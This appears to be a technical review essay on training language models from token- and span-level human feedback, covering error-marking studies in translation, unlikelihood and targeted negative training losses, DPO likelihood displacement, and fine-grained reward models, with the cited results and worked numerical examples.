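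The translators checked GPT-4's suggestions. When GPT-4 had marked a single error, they deleted the mark 28% of the time. They made as many changes at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't gradually start to accept everything. When GPT-4 had marked no errors, they added none in 88% of cases. Zouhar and colleagues found that skipping the segments GPT-4 left unmarked would save almost a quarter of the budget and hardly change the ranking of translation systems. A developer collecting training data would have to weigh this saving against the errors missed in the other 12%.

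The researchers also repeated the test with planted random words that GPT-4's marks did not cover. Assisted translators marked 71% of these words, compared with 56% for those without assistance, so the suggestions evidently didn't make them overlook obvious errors elsewhere. Assisted translators were less likely to give the damaged translation a lower score, though (76% compared with 86%). The false marks that Riley and colleagues planted are a better test of whether people reject false alarms.

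Agreement between translators rose. The correlation between the scores two people assigned by hand went from 0.38 to 0.53. The correlation between scores calculated from their marks rose more, from 0.33 to 0.67, but this is weaker evidence because both people started from the same marks and would have agreed even if neither had changed anything.

People who work from a model's marks can also repeat its mistakes. GPT-4's translations ranked first by both GPT-4's marks and the assisted translators' scores, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that the method favors systems built on the same model as the error detector. A developer who uses a model to suggest marks on its own output may therefore miss errors the model can't recognize.

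How much automatic error marking helps depends on who checks it. In the study by Riley and colleagues, one of the two automatic systems was the same GPT-4-based detector, but the professional raters, working from scratch, marked 2.7 times as many errors as the systems did. Automatic marks give such thorough annotators only part of what they would mark themselves, which may be why starting from them saved so little time.

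### Two texts side by side

An annotator who sees one translation at a time may mark an error in one and overlook the same error in another. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing both translations together prevents this. Professional translators marked errors under the MQM protocol in one translation at a time, then in two translations on the same screen. In a third setting, they only rated which of two translations was better, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The same three people judged each translation in all three settings.

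The comparison made each translator's marks much more consistent. The researchers measured how consistently a translator marked errors that occurred in two translations of the same text. Consistency rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese-English and from 45% to 79% for English-German. It also rose between translations that had not appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese-English and from 46% to 64% for English-German, perhaps because comparing texts made the translators more alert to certain errors.

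This kind of consistency is valuable for training, because if unmarked words count as good, contradictory labels on the same phrase partly cancel out.

Agreement between different translators improved less. When translators marked errors side by side, Krippendorff's alpha for which translation was better, or whether they tied, rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese-English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English-German. When they only chose the better translation, alpha was 0.24 for both language pairs. Judgments of whole texts were no more reliable than rankings computed from error marks, at least for these translations, which the researchers had paired for their similar quality. Song and colleagues suspect that choosing without marking is harder because people must weigh accuracy, style and other qualities at once.

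The researchers estimate that choosing alone costs about a third less than MQM, but it produces no marks. They give no cost for marking side by side. The translators did the ordinary MQM work in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so another year of experience may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also excluded the Chinese-English segments annotated by one person who marked far more errors than the others, which left 220 of 377.

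Seeing two texts also changes which errors people notice. In Chinese-English, translators marked more major accuracy errors when they saw translations side by side than they had before. The researchers checked 50 segments from one system, and many of these errors had no mark at all in the earlier round. A second translation probably helps by offering another reading of the source, which makes a mistranslation stand out even when it reads smoothly. Seeing two chatbot answers together could help in the same way, because a fact that differs between them is a natural place to look for a mistake.

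### Steering the model as it writes

In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist's second suggestion was to let people guide the model while it writes. If the user replaces "Canada" with "France" as soon as it appears, the developer learns which token should be more likely, which marking "Canada" alone would not show. The model then continues from "France", so the user doesn't have to judge a passage about Canada that follows from the mistake. Few researchers have tested this kind of guidance with people.

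*generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test. The interface shows the model's most probable continuations as a tree, with one token at each node. The user can follow a different branch, type another word, or fine-tune the model on the text up to a chosen point. In a demonstration with GPT-2, the most probable branch described the United States as "a nation of immigrants, of immigrants, of immigrants". Switching to the second branch gave "of immigrants from all over the globe".

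Six people without a background in language models used the tree to write a short article with GPT-2, in sessions of 15 to 25 minutes. They found it easy to use and said it helped them spot repetition and find new ideas. But they complained about the manual effort, and some wanted to choose between whole sentences instead of tokens. One said the model was "working against him" as he steered. The tree shows only the model's top candidates. The interface could also suggest replacement words from a graph of related concepts, which participants found helpful. The study didn't compare steering with other ways of giving feedback.

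The participants didn't try the fine-tuning either, because the researchers left it out to save time. In a separate test without users, Spinner and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on "The american bullfrog is the largest animal". The probability of "animal" after the preceding words rose from 5% to 26% after one training step and 83% after two. A single choice can change a model this quickly, so a careless one can quickly make it overconfident.

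In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation* (Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler, 2018), the system paused when it was unsure of the next word and asked a simulated user to rate the translation so far. It needed about five ratings per sentence, and the model learned more from them than from ratings of complete translations.

*Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation* (Lam, Schamoni and Riezler, 2019) describes a later version that collected feedback on individual words. The simulated user could keep or delete an uncertain word, and in one condition could also replace it. The system then updated its parameters and produced a new translation that followed these decisions. This process took a little over three rounds per sentence.

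On French-English news, keeping and deleting words raised BLEU from 24.7 to 28.2, and also allowing replacements raised it to 28.5. Training on fully corrected sentences gave 29.1. Replacements mattered more for German-English, where BLEU rose from 22.7 to 25.3 without them and to 26.9 with them, compared with 27.4 for full corrections. Allowing replacements also reduced the number of decisions the user made, from almost 14 per sentence to about 7 for French-English. The sentences averaged 23 words, so answering even these selective questions would be a lot of work for a person.

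The simulated user compared each uncertain word with the word in the same position in a reference translation. It never hesitated or overlooked an error, and it rejected good translations that used different words. Kreutzer and colleagues compared marks simulated from references with human marks and found the simulated ones too harsh for this reason. *Interactive Text Generation* (2023) also used a simulated user to test a system that revises drafts. None of the simulations includes the time a real translator would need to read the changed translation in every round.

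## Experiments that train directly on marked errors

The obvious way to train on marked errors is to raise the log-probability of unmarked tokens and lower that of marked ones. This slightly improved Kreutzer and colleagues' translation model. Later experiments mostly still raise the log-probability of unmarked tokens, which is ordinary likelihood training, but change how they treat marked ones.

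### Why the obvious loss misbehaves

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. One way to compare losses is to calculate how hard a training step pushes down the logit of a bad token with probability p.

| Loss on the bad token | Push | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.98 |
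|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood, log p | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) | p | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Linear, p | p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Negative likelihood, the obvious loss for marked errors, pushes hardest on tokens that the model has almost stopped writing. This loss has no lower limit, while the likelihood loss on good tokens can't fall below zero, so the penalties can outweigh everything the model learns from the good tokens.

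Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop models from repeating themselves. Without it, 43% of the word sequences their model wrote were repeats when it always chose the most probable next token, compared with 0.5% in human text. They then trained on human text with the usual likelihood loss plus an unlikelihood penalty on words that had already appeared in the passage. In another version, the model wrote its own continuations and they penalized every token in a repeated sequence. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind greatly reduced the repetition.

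The repetition experiments needed no annotators, since a computer can find repeated words. They also used human text, which has a correct next token at each position. The likelihood loss raised that token's probability, while the penalty lowered the probability of other tokens. By contrast, an annotator who marks "Canada" as an error in a model's output doesn't supply the correct word.

*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the unlikelihood loss pushes hardest against the tokens that the model is most sure of, which are often punctuation and other trivial tokens. If an annotator's highlight includes a comma with a probability of 0.98, the loss pushes harder against the comma than against the wrong word beside it. *RIFT* (2026), which trains on good and bad samples, replaces the logarithm for the bad ones with a linear approximation, which pushes only weakly when the probability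 is very high or very low.

All three losses also raise the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of these gains the most, whether or not it is right. Suppose that after "Paris, the capital of" a poor model gives "Spain" a probability of 0.6, "Canada" 0.3 and "France" 0.1, and an annotator marks "Canada" as an error. Negative likelihood raises the logit of "Spain" by 0.6 and that of "France" by only 0.1. After the softmax, the probability of "France" falls slightly, and the same happens with unlikelihood. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. *SPS* (2026) also describes it in reinforcement learning, where penalties on improbable tokens concentrate the model's output on tokens that were already probable.

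### Training with Annotations

The most direct test of the 2020 proposal uses the marks that professional translators make for WMT. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Training with Annotations and applied it to the MQM marks from 2020 and 2021. These cover about 28,000 English-German and 31,000 Chinese-English translations, roughly ten for each source text. The marks are noisy. In the comparison by Almaghout and colleagues, the F1 for overlap between two people's spans never exceeded 0.51.

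The method treats the tokens of a translation in three ways. Before the first marked error, it uses the ordinary likelihood loss. On each marked span it uses

L(span) = −|w| log(1 − p_span)

where p_span is the probability of the whole span, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight |w| is the error's MQM penalty (5 or 1), or 0.1 for minor punctuation. Correct tokens after the first error get no loss at all. They continue a text that the trained model should no longer write, so at best they are irrelevant to it, and at worst they add noise.

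The researchers' example shows why the loss covers a span. The right translation is "Give me an example of a blessing in adversity", but the system wrote "a blessing in disguise". The model splits "disguise" into the tokens "dis" and "guise". The mistake is choosing "dis", because "guise" is the best continuation of "a blessing in dis".

Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "guise" 0.98. The span has a probability of 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. With a weight of 1, the loss pushes down the logit of each token t by

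p_span / (1 − p_span) × (1 − p_t)

The first factor is 0.49/0.51 = 0.96, so the span loss pushes "dis" down by 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48 and "guise" down by 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.02. A separate unlikelihood loss on each token would push them down by 0.5 and 0.98, so it would mainly teach the model not to finish the word. Even after the probability of "dis" has fallen to 0.1, the separate loss still pushes "guise" down by 0.98, while the span loss pushes it down by only 0.002.

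This rule pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and those aren't always the wrong ones. Suppose an annotator marks "Li-Ion 5000 mAh" and only the number is wrong. If the model gave "Li-Ion" a probability of 0.4 and "5000" a probability of 0.9, the push on "Li-Ion" is six times as strong as the push on "5000". In other kinds of text too, the least probable tokens may not be the most important. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* shows a solution to a math problem in which the tokens that most changed the chance of success were different from the ones with low probability.

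The span loss also becomes very weak on long highlights, so it suits short errors like those that translators mark. If a span has ten tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, the whole span has a probability of 0.028 and each token gets a push of less than 0.01. Annotators for CH-Wang and colleagues highlighted passages of about 80 words. Even at 0.9 per token, an 80-token span has a probability of 0.0002, so the loss would teach the model almost nothing.

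**Results.** Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues started from a translation model with 602 million parameters. They trained it on translations from systems that were better on average, so it could improve just by imitating them. They compared their method with supervised fine-tuning on the same translations and with DPO on pairs of translations with different total error scores. Some runs also included one human reference translation of each source text. The table gives scores from two automatic metrics, MetricX (lower is better) and COMET (higher is better).

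| Training | English-German MetricX | COMET | Chinese-English MetricX | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
| Supervised | 3.57 | 0.481 | 4.25 | 0.255 |
| DPO | 3.79 | 0.455 | 4.07 | 0.113 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.94 | 0.507 | 4.09 | 0.277 |
| With references: supervised | 3.16 | 0.491 | 4.09 | 0.271 |
| With references: supervised, error-free texts only | 2.95 | 0.499 | 4.00 | 0.289 |
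| With references: DPO | 3.56 | 0.442 | 4.06 | 0.113 |
| With references: unlikelihood on whole translations | 3.16 | 0.485 | 3.99 | 0.284 |
| With references: Training with Annotations | 2.88 | 0.513 | 3.97 | 0.290 |

For English-German, training on the marks clearly beat both alternatives that used the same translations. It reduced the MetricX score by 1.26, twice the 0.63 reduction from supervised training. The gain was smaller for Chinese-English, where DPO did about as well on MetricX but had a far lower COMET score.

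The marks appear to matter less when reference translations are available. The researchers discarded every translation with a marked error and ran ordinary supervised training on the rest together with the references. For English-German, this gave a score of 2.95 and 95% of the improvement that Training with Annotations achieved with the same data. The remaining difference was statistically significant, but a developer with good references could have got most of the benefit by having people label each translation as flawed or clean. However, references won't always be available, and as models improve, human translations are less likely to be better than their output. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues note that many systems already surpassed the references in WMT's 2024 campaign.

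Discarding translations known to contain an error helped, but penalizing them did not. For English-German, applying the unlikelihood loss to each flawed translation as a whole did no better than supervised training.

The DPO baseline was also sensitive to how translations were paired. When the researchers always used the reference as the preferred translation, the English-German score rose to between 5.5 and 6.3, which was worse than before training. The table reports results from the best pairing method they found, which used all pairs of translations with different scores.

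To see which parts of the method helped, the researchers added them one at a time, without references. For English-German, the score (lower is better) was 3.57 with supervised training on every token, 3.49 when they left the marked tokens out of the loss, and 3.33 when they penalized them. Dropping the correct tokens after the first error reduced it to 2.94, a bigger improvement than the other two steps combined. For Chinese-English, the scores were 4.25, 4.12, 4.09 and 4.09, so the last step didn't change the score.

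So the largest gain in English-German came from knowing where the first error starts, which is less information than a full set of marks. An annotator who only had to find the first error could stop reading there. But the researchers didn't test a model trained only on the text before the first error, so it is unclear how much the other marks would add.

They also tried negative likelihood on the spans in place of unlikelihood. The English-German score rose from 2.94 to 3.48 and the Chinese-English score from 4.09 to 4.73, both worse than supervised training. The data may have contributed, because many of the errors came from other systems and the model may never have been likely to make them. Negative likelihood pushes hardest against such errors, while unlikelihood has almost no effect on them.

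**Limits of the experiment.** The model was small even for 2024, and no person judged the new translations. MetricX may favor the method because it was trained on the same two years of MQM marks, but COMET, which was not trained on them, ranks the methods similarly for English-German.

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues did not include a reinforcement learning baseline. Reinforcement learning on new samples would need a model to mark the errors in them, and their best annotator model reached a character F1 of only 0.19 against human marks, well below the agreement between translators. This is a good reason to use the human marks directly, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have done worse, because a reward model can be useful without locating each error exactly.

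### What missed errors do

A method that treats unmarked tokens as good also trains on the errors that annotators missed. If 11 of every 100 tokens are bad and annotators mark 60% of those, they mark 6.6 tokens and miss 4.4. About 4.7% of the 93.4 unmarked tokens are then bad, which is still much better than the 11% when training on every token.

In the English-German data, however, 11% is the share of tokens that translators marked, which may be lower than the share that were bad. If they found 60% of the bad tokens, the true share was 18%, and about 8% of the unmarked tokens were bad.

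How much damage this does depends on who wrote the text. Suppose that in a certain context the training data contains a particular error with frequency q, annotators mark a fraction m of its occurrences, and the model gives it probability p. With likelihood training on unmarked tokens and a separate unlikelihood loss of weight 1 on marked ones, the average push on the error's logit is

q(1 − m) − p

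A positive number raises the logit. If other systems make an error 10% of the time and annotators mark 60% of the cases, the error appears unmarked 4% of the time. A model that makes the error 5% of the time will learn to make it less often, but one that makes it 2% of the time will learn to make it more often. Training on marked output from other systems can therefore make a model worse where it was already better than those systems.

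On the model's own samples, q equals p and the push is −mp, so missed errors only weaken the correction.

The same calculation shows that a penalty is worth its risks mainly for mistakes that the model makes often. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) distinguishes methods that ignore bad tokens, by giving them zero weight, from methods that penalize them. On the model's own samples, ignoring the marked tokens gives a push of −mp(1 − p). For an error with a probability of 5%, this is 95% of the effect of penalizing it, because raising the probability of the correct alternatives already lowers that of the error. For an error with a probability of 50%, it is half.

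Ignoring bad examples also has a drawback. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which discusses rewards for whole answers, notes that removing answers with negative rewards prevents the model from collapsing but keeps it closer to the data, so it can make less progress before it needs new samples.

Missed errors may also explain part of the gain from dropping correct tokens after the first marked error. The share of text marked as errors varied widely between English-German translations, with a mean of 11% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If translations with a marked error also tend to contain more missed errors, dropping the rest of the text removes many of them. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

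### Specifying where the probability should go

An earlier paper with the same first author specifies where the lost probability goes. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) start from a model that is good in most respects and try to remove one kind of fault while changing as little else as possible.

At a marked token, the target is the original model's distribution with that token's probability set to zero and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. If the original model gave "France" 0.80, "Canada" 0.15 and "Spain" 0.05, marking "Canada" changes the target to 0.94 for "France" and 0.06 for "Spain". At an unmarked token, the target is the original distribution. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the model and these targets over the whole vocabulary at each position. This requires keeping a copy of the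 original model in memory, as does RLHF with a KL penalty.

The target avoids the squeezing effect because it keeps the other tokens in their original proportions, but "Spain" still rises from 5% to 6%. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi warn that the method can make unmarked bad words more common. A developer can mark those later, and since each mark only sets one token to zero, the order of the marks doesn't affect the final target.

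The experiments used T5, a model with 220 million parameters, and automatic labels in place of human ones. In one experiment T5 wrote replies to online comments, and a classifier marked the toxic words. The table compares methods that reduced the share of toxic replies by at least 75%. BLEU measures how similar the replies are to the original model's, and the last two columns count obvious glitches in the output.

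| Loss | BLEU | Toxic replies | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 8.2% | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | 13.6 | 1.8% | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 37.1 | 1.7% | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted Negative Training | 60.2 | 1.0% | 21 | 3 |

The two older losses included likelihood training on the unmarked tokens. Without it, the model wrote only gibberish after a few training steps. The stray question marks are unsurprising, since the unlikelihood loss doesn't specify a replacement, and "??" lowers it as much as a polite word does.

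The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, on made-up names and numbers in news summaries. The versions that stayed closest to the original model couldn't cut hallucinations by three quarters. One version that could produced text about as similar to the original as unlikelihood training did, with a BLEU of 49 against 50, but with 67 stray question marks instead of 324. With a billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2, the method gave better results than the older losses until hallucinations had been reduced by about 50%. Beyond that, the older losses preserved more of the original text but introduced many more glitches.

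The researchers repeated the toxicity experiment using labeled comments that people had written, instead of the model's own output. With these comments, every method changed the model more than necessary. This supports nostalgebraist's suggestion that annotators should mark samples from the model being trained.

Training with Annotations ignores correct tokens that come after an error, while Targeted Negative Training includes them because they helped keep the model close to the original. These choices don't necessarily conflict, because Training with Annotations would be imitating another system's text at those positions, while Targeted Negative Training only holds the model to its own earlier predictions.

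### When the preferred token loses probability too

Even when the annotator names a replacement token, training with DPO may not make it more likely. If the annotator prefers "France" to "Canada", DPO can train on the pair, but its loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. Both can fall, with the probability going to other tokens, as long as the one for "Canada" falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that it occurs even when each answer is a single token.

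In one experiment, models had to agree or disagree with statements in one word. Each model first learned to give the preferred answer and was then trained with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely. In other cases the shift was harmless. Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

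The cause is how models represent tokens. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state, a vector that summarizes the text so far. Training on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. This raises the logit of any token whose vector points the same way.

Suppose each word's vector has two coordinates, one for how affirmative the word is and one for how common it is as a short answer. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" be (−2, 0) and "Yes" be (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1). A small step in that direction changes the logit of "Never" by −2 units, "No" by 0 and "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but "Yes" gains more than either because "No" is less negative than "Never", so the step also favors affirmative words.

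Marking single tokens can have the same effect. If "France" is by far the most probable alternative, penalizing "Canada" moves the internal state in almost the same direction as preferring "France" to "Canada". Microsoft's pivotal-token pairs for Phi-4 also consist of single tokens, so precise labels don't remove the risk.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Write H⁺ for the sum of the model's internal states while it reads the preferred answer and H⁻ for the same sum over the rejected one. The score is

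⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

and a higher value means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. (For single tokens the two sums are identical and the score is always zero, so the output vectors alone decide what happens.)

The effect can defeat the purpose of training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented this and worked better than adding a likelihood loss on the preferred answer.

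This is awkward for feedback that changes only a few words, since the two texts in each pair are nearly identical. Displacement may be why ordinary DPO sometimes broke the model that CH-Wang and colleagues trained on small rewriting steps, although they didn't test for it.

### Human marks on larger models

Two experiments from 2023 used human feedback on parts of a text to train larger models, both of which describe images. People also judged the results, which they did not do for the translation or toxicity method above.

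Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had ten annotators label segments of 16,000 image descriptions by InstructBLIP as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", which covers subjective remarks such as a comment on the mood of a scene. They trained the model on each labeled segment y with the loss

−log σ(±β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)])

where x is everything before the segment and the sign is plus for accurate segments and minus for inaccurate ones. This is DPO's loss applied to one segment instead of a pair. The push fades once a segment has become much more or much less probable than it was under the original model, so the penalty can't grow without limit.

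People then checked descriptions of 50 new images. The share of truthful content, not counting analysis, rose from 71% to 83%. Gunjal and colleagues also used the same labels to train a reward model, had the original InstructBLIP write several descriptions of each image, and kept the one with the best score. Choosing from 16 descriptions gave 82%, and choosing from 64 gave 87%. Direct training therefore did about as well as choosing from 16 descriptions, while needing only one description per image. With only 50 images, the difference between 83% and 87% may be due to chance. The researchers didn't use the reward model for reinforcement learning. They also noticed that the trained model's descriptions were slightly more generic than before.

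In another run they treated sentences of analysis as bad, and the truthful share was 70%, no better than before training. InstructBLIP often ends with one, and the researchers suspect that penalizing it made the model keep writing after it had run out of accurate things to describe. The labels were reasonable judgments of the sentences, but training on them affected when the model stopped.

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) collected corrections instead of marks. Annotators rewrote the false segments in 1,400 responses, changing an average of 2.65 segments in each. The paper then trained a model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, using a version of DPO that gives each token in a corrected segment five times the weight of an unchanged token. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 chips.

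On 146 test questions, the share of responses in which people found a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. But two comparisons in the paper suggest that the weighted corrections deserve only part of the credit:

- Fine-tuning on an existing set of human-written answers about images, with no corrections, already reduced the share to 65.1%. That is half of the improvement.
- Ordinary DPO on the corrections, with equal weights for all tokens, gave 57.5%. The extra weight on corrected segments therefore made a difference of about three responses.

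The corrections seem to have been more efficient than ordinary preference labels. With 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 preference labels from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. LLaVA-RLHF's own model was trained with reinforcement learning and hallucinated in 72.6% of responses. It started from a different base model and used different data, so comparing the two projects' models can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the feedback.

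To train on corrections, software must align the original text with the edited version to find which tokens a person changed. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) applies the unlikelihood loss to words that people removed from summaries. It warns that the alignment can fail when the edits are extensive, so that training rewards or penalizes the wrong tokens. The software also can't tell whether an edit corrects an error or reflects the editor's taste.

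More recent methods often use larger units or get their labels from a model. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels the factual accuracy of each sentence, so that DPO doesn't reward false sentences in a preferred answer or penalize true ones in a rejected answer.

*Forgetting* (2025) labels individual tokens without annotators, using a quality score that it computes from the model's own predictions. Treating the top 70 to 80% of tokens as good worked best. The natural threshold of zero, which treats only tokens with a positive score as good, made the results worse. Human marks have no such adjustable threshold, because each annotator has already decided how bad a token must be before marking it.

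## Reward models that score parts of a text

Marks are most useful on the model's own samples, but people can't keep marking new samples as the model changes. A developer can instead train a reward model on the marks, use it to score parts of each new sample, and apply reinforcement learning to raise those scores. This preserves the annotators' detailed judgments but gives up nostalgebraist's aim of avoiding reinforcement learning.

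### What the reward model adds

A reward model averages over annotators' judgments. Suppose annotators mark "Canada" as an error a third of the time and "France" 1% of the time. A classifier trained on many such cases learns these frequencies and can apply them to sentences that no annotator has read.

The result of training then depends heavily on how the developer converts the probabilities into rewards. If a token with error probability q gets a reward of 1 − 2q, "Canada" gets +0.33 and "France" gets +0.98, so reinforcement learning will favor "France". If the developer rounds each probability to the more likely label, both tokens get +1 and the rewards no longer favor "France".

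Averaging can't recover errors that annotators always miss. The reward model also takes up memory and has to run on every sample, and the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Fine-Grained RLHF

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They fine-tuned the language model T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers to questions, each with supporting Wikipedia passages. Fifteen crowdworkers who had passed a test then checked the model's answer to each of about 3,350 other questions. They marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that the passages contradicted or didn't support. They also listed missing information and corrected the answer.

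Two workers rarely chose exactly the same boundaries, so the researchers moved the labels to larger units. They labeled relevance for each clause (any stretch between commas or semicolons), factual accuracy for each sentence, and completeness for the whole answer, because missing information has no token to label. Two workers agreed on 83% of clauses, 92% of sentences and 85% of whole answers. Given the error rates in the training data, these figures correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.66 for relevance and 0.60 for completeness.

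The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model classified 69.6% of clauses correctly, and the factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. The factual model's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "no error" would have been right for about 68% of the sentences in its training data.

The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while a model trained on ordinary preferences picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that judging a specific fault is less ambiguous than judging overall quality. That is plausible, but the completeness labels may also have been easier to predict because software built those pairs by matching answers to passages.

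The reinforcement learning step used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Each clause received +0.3 or −0.3 for relevance and each sentence +0.5 or −0.5 for accuracy, applied at the last token of the clause or sentence. The completeness score, multiplied by 0.3, was added at the end of the text, and every token had a KL penalty.

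Marking an answer took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65. Preference annotation took the same time per question, but annotators compared all six pairs among four answers. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

In a human evaluation on 200 test questions, the fine-grained model made fewer errors of both marked types than the preference-trained model. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. Annotators preferred the fine-grained model overall in 30.5% of comparisons and the preference-trained model in 24.5%. If they compared 200 pairs, a gap at least this large would arise by chance almost 30% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that detailed rewards reduced the faults they targeted, but it doesn't clearly show that people liked the answers more.

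A second experiment tests finer rewards more cleanly because both conditions used the same source of reward. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector called Perspective. In one condition, the model received a single score for the finished text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence equal to the drop in toxicity, which was negative if toxicity rose. If toxicity goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.6, then 0.5, the three rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They add up to −0.5, the negative of the final toxicity, so this is a potential-based reward, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved does not change the optimal policy. Both conditions therefore favor the same finished texts and differ only in how they assign credit within a text.

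The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one. This averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with whole-text rewards and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer steps and hardly affected fluency. The KL penalty and other settings were tuned separately for each condition, so they differed too. Still, the result is good evidence that dividing up a reward can help reinforcement learning even when it adds no new judgment about the finished text.

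### Edits as a source of token labels

A developer can have someone improve an answer with as few changes as possible and treat the changed tokens as labels, instead of asking for marks. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, propose that human annotators or language models make these edits. In their experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2 made all the edits, starting from the less preferred answer in each pair of an existing dataset.

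Their reward model gives every token a score, and the score of an answer is the average over its tokens. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the edited answer preferred to the original. If the two answers have the same length T and the unchanged tokens receive the same scores in both, those scores cancel and the loss becomes

L = −log σ( (1/T) [Σ r(new tokens) − Σ r(replaced tokens)] )

Training raises the scores of the new tokens and lowers those of the tokens they replaced. In practice, edits also change the length of an answer, and they can change the scores of unchanged words that follow them, because those words now have a different context.

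*TLCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to edit the rejected answer, giving it the preferred answer as a guide to what was missing. Software compared the rejected answer with its edited version, labeling deleted or replaced tokens negative, new ones positive and the rest neutral. A classifier then learned to predict the probability D that a token is positive, with a target of 0.5 for neutral tokens. During PPO, each token received a reward of 2D − 1, which ranges from −1 to +1.

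Both groups also trained a model on the edited pairs with an ordinary whole-answer reward. This separates the effect of the edits from the effect of token rewards.

| Training data and reward | Xu and colleagues: win rate against a reference model | Yoon and colleagues: MT-Bench, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference pairs, whole-answer reward | 46.5% | 4.68 |
| Edited pairs, whole-answer reward | 51.2% | 4.21 |
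| Edited pairs, token rewards | 51.6% | 5.04 |

The two experiments differ on where the improvement came from. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the edited data accounted for 4.7 of the 5.1 points, and token rewards added 0.4, well within the margin of error of 1.8. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, the edited data alone made the model worse, and token rewards more than offset the loss.

The baseline in the first experiment may explain part of the conflict. Xu and colleagues took its score from an earlier paper instead of training it themselves. Claude also judged the final answers, so edits by Claude 2 may have taught the model a style that Claude favors. The token rewards did cut the time PPO needed to reach its best performance from 4 hours to 2.

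Yoon and colleagues also tried rounding the graded rewards to +1, 0 and −1. The MT-Bench score fell from 5.04 to 4.89, as expected if rounding discards information about uncertain tokens. Five people also chose the best of four models' answers to 100 prompts, and they picked the model trained with graded token rewards 45% of the time. This is the only human judgment in either study. The classifier agreed with 81.4% of GPT-4's token labels, but nobody compared those labels with human ones.

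### Critiques matched to spans

People often explain what is wrong with a text without marking the words at fault. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such explanations to decide which tokens to reward. GPT-4o reasoned about an answer, wrote a critique, and then listed good and bad spans that the critique supported. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write such critiques and span lists for new answers. During PPO, tokens in good spans received a reward of +1, tokens in bad spans −1, and all others 0.

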